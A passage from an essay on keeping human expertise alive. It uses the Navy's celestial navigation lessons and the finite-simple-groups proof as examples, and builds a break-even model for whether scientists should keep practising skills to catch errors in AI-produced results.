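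The Navy's revival of celestial navigation was smaller than the headlines suggested. The Academy's lessons took three hours of a longer course mostly about GPS, radar and other modern methods, and Ocean Navigator points out that they left out the core of a celestial navigator's work. The U.S. Navy says that nearly 600 trainee officers also encountered the subject on summer training boats. *Navy Reinstates Celestial Navigation Course* reports that the Navy added the subject to its manual of what every officer must know, so that later instructors could not quietly drop it.

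Three hours is little time to spend, but it probably teaches little skill, and most of that would fade within a year or two, according to the figures for skill decay. The officers would still know that the method exists and what the instrument is for. That might be enough for someone on board to relearn the method from a manual if the satellites failed, especially a few days from land.

Catching a false GPS position is harder. A star sight is an independent check because it doesn't rely on the satellite signal, which an attacker can falsify. But an officer has to take sights regularly to notice that anything is wrong, and three hours of lessons years ago won't make anyone do that. A sextant position is also commonly off by a mile or more, so it would expose only a large error, just as estimating an answer with rounded numbers exposes only large errors on a calculator.

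### Writing out a proof before its experts retire

Mathematicians have tried to save their knowledge of finite simple groups by writing it down properly while the experts are still alive. A group is a collection of operations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all other finite groups are built. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

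The theorem classifying the finite simple groups can be stated in a sentence, but its proof runs to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100 authors. The mathematician Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated the work, declared it finished in 1981. Specialists later recognised that one major case was incomplete. Two of them closed the gap only in 2004, according to Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics*. Very few people could have noticed the gap or repaired it.

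By 2015, perhaps only four people alive understood the whole proof, and they were between 66 and 71 years old. One of them, Stephen Smith, told Scientific American (2015), "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." In 1982, Gorenstein had recruited two colleagues to help him write a shorter, better organised version of perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 pages. He died in 1992, and in 2015 just over half of the new version was in print.

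The project takes a lot of experts' time, and few young mathematicians want to spend years on a theorem that others have already proved. Inna Capdeboscq, one of the exceptions, joined because a member of the original team had taught her and asked for her help. The University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* describes the work as the effort of a small group. It suggests that an archive does not save the effort of keeping skilled people, because its writers need the skill themselves. Remmert and Waldecker are also collecting interviews and personal papers from contributors. These may preserve how the mathematicians thought and organised themselves, which journal articles leave out.

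Software could now do part of this job. If someone translated the whole proof into Lean, mathematicians would no longer have to worry about another gap in it. But they could still end up using the theorem as a "black box", as Ronald Solomon, another of the four, calls it.

### An invented institute decides whether practice pays

This invented example shows which quantities matter. An institute produces 200 results a year with AI, and 5% of them, or ten, contain a serious error. Other checks catch 70% of these errors, leaving three. If keeping a certain skill raises the share of those three that scientists catch by 20 percentage points, it stops 0.6 more errors a year, or three every five years.

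The institute employs ten scientists at $150,000 a year each, and each spends 5% of the year on practice. The practice costs $75,000 a year. Dividing this by 0.6 gives $125,000, so the skill pays only if a missed error costs more than that on average. In general, the break-even cost of a missed error is

$$L = \frac{C}{N\,e\,(1-c)\,g}$$

where $C$ is the yearly cost of practice, $N$ the number of results, $e$ the share with a serious error, $c$ the share of those that other checks catch, and $g$ the detection gap on the errors that remain.

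At these salaries, $125,000 is ten months of one scientist's work. A mistake in a paper that nobody uses will never cost that much. If a false result leads two scientists to spend a year on follow-up experiments, it wastes $300,000, and the practice would have been worth it. Whether the practice is worth it depends heavily on the figures used in the calculation.

| Change to the example | Extra errors caught per year | Yearly cost of practice | Break-even cost of a missed error |
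|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | $75,000 | $125,000 |
| Other checks catch 90% | 0.2 | $75,000 | $375,000 |
| Only 1% of results have a serious error | 0.12 | $75,000 | $625,000 |
| The detection gap is 5 points | 0.15 | $75,000 | $500,000 |
| AI produces 2,000 results a year | 6 | $75,000 | $12,500 |
| Practice takes 1% of the year and works as well | 0.6 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Two specialists practise and check only the riskiest results, which contain half the errors | 0.3 | $15,000 | $50,000 |

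If AI made errors in only 1% of results and other checks caught 90% of those, the break-even cost would rise to nearly $1.9 million. Few scientific errors are that expensive, so continued progress in AI could make the practice a waste of money within a few years. But AI will also produce more results, which would lower the break-even cost as long as the ten scientists can still check them all. At 2,000 results a year, each scientist would have to check 200 instead of 20, and would probably check them less well.

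The example favours practice in two ways. First, it assumes that scientists who stopped practising would lose their whole advantage in detecting errors. If they kept half of it, stopping would let through only 0.3 more errors a year, and the break-even cost would double to $250,000. Second, it ignores false alarms. If the skilled scientists wrongly rejected an extra 2% of the 190 sound results, and each false alarm took $5,000 of work to clear up, practice would cost another $19,000 a year. That would raise the break-even cost from $125,000 to about $157,000.

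The size of the gap is the least certain input. Section 8 showed how many scientists a study needs to measure one. If a study put the gap at 20 points but the true figure could be between 10 and 30, the break-even cost could be between about $83,000 and $250,000. An institute whose typical missed error costs $150,000 could not tell from such a study whether to pay for the practice.

### Everyone, a few specialists or an archive

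In the table, having two specialists practise instead of all ten scientists cuts the break-even cost by more than half. If 50 institutes like this one jointly employed six full-time specialists, each institute would pay $18,000. Checking one result a day each, the specialists could cover about an eighth of the institutes' combined 10,000 results a year. If that eighth contained half the errors, the break-even cost would be $60,000.

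The weak point of a reserve of specialists is that other scientists must choose which results to send them, and a scientist who has never had the skill may not know what makes a result risky. Sending results at random avoids this problem, but a random eighth of the results would contain only about an eighth of the errors, and the break-even cost would rise to $240,000. The reserve therefore works best when other scientists know enough to be suspicious, which may require some early training but perhaps no regular practice.

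A reserve also has to replace its members. If each specialist works for thirty years, a group of six must train a new one every five years on average. The finite-group experts illustrate the risk when one generation does most of the work and few people follow. The specialists also need real results to work on, because standard exercises seem to have done little to prepare the pilots in Section 5 for unfamiliar failures.

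How far away help is also matters. A ship at sea can't send for a navigator, and an attack on GPS could strand many ships at once, so the Navy has reason to keep some skill in navigating without GPS on every ship. A laboratory can usually send its data to a specialist and wait. A shared reserve of specialists would fail the laboratories only if they all needed it at once, for example after someone found a fault in an AI system that thousands of them had used.

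An archive is enough only if someone can work from it. An institute could test this once a year by giving a newcomer the records of an old analysis and asking her to redo it without AI or help from the people who did it. Where she gets stuck would show what the records leave out, while the people who could fill the gaps are still at the institute. After its earlier warhead programme, NNSA similarly concluded that it should demonstrate its processes early and often.

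### Rare disasters and other missing costs

The break-even calculation uses the average cost of a missed error, but most institutes will never see an error that costs close to the average. Suppose 99 of every 100 missed errors cost $10,000 and the other costs $20 million. The average is about $210,000, so the practice is worth paying for in the original example. But if skilled scientists catch 0.6 extra errors a year, the institute would wait about 167 years, on average, for them to catch an expensive one. Its managers could review a decade of practice, see no benefit and cancel it, even though paying for it had been the right decision.

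People can also use the risk of a rare disaster to justify keeping almost any skill. The loss of the Sleipner platform cost about $700 million. A skill that costs $75,000 a year to keep would pay for itself if its chance of preventing such a loss were greater than about 1 in 9,300 each year. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and the same reasoning could be used to demand that engineers keep practising with slide rules. The argument deserves weight only when its supporters can explain how the error would happen, why other checks would miss it and how the skill would reveal it. An engineer could have explained all this for a hand estimate of Sleipner's walls.

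Errors often harm people other than those who pay for the practice that could prevent them. Much of the harm from Geoffrey Chang's mirror-image protein structures, for example, fell on biochemists in other laboratories. An institute that counts only its own losses will therefore keep less skill than is best for science as a whole. Competition makes this worse, since a laboratory that spends 5% of its time on practice publishes a little less than its rivals, and a hiring committee can count papers more easily than errors avoided. Funders could correct this by paying for practice or supporting a shared reserve of skill.

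The calculation also counts only one benefit of practice. The same two hours a week might prepare a scientist to carry on if a tool fails and help her teach students. The calculation leaves out the value of understanding something for its own sake, too. Capdeboscq says of the list of finite simple groups that unless people know what every object on it is, "it's just a bunch of symbols". That is a reason to learn the proof even if missed errors do no harm, so no break-even figure can show how much time the proof deserves. Mathematicians have to decide that for themselves, as they already do when they choose to work on problems with no expected use.
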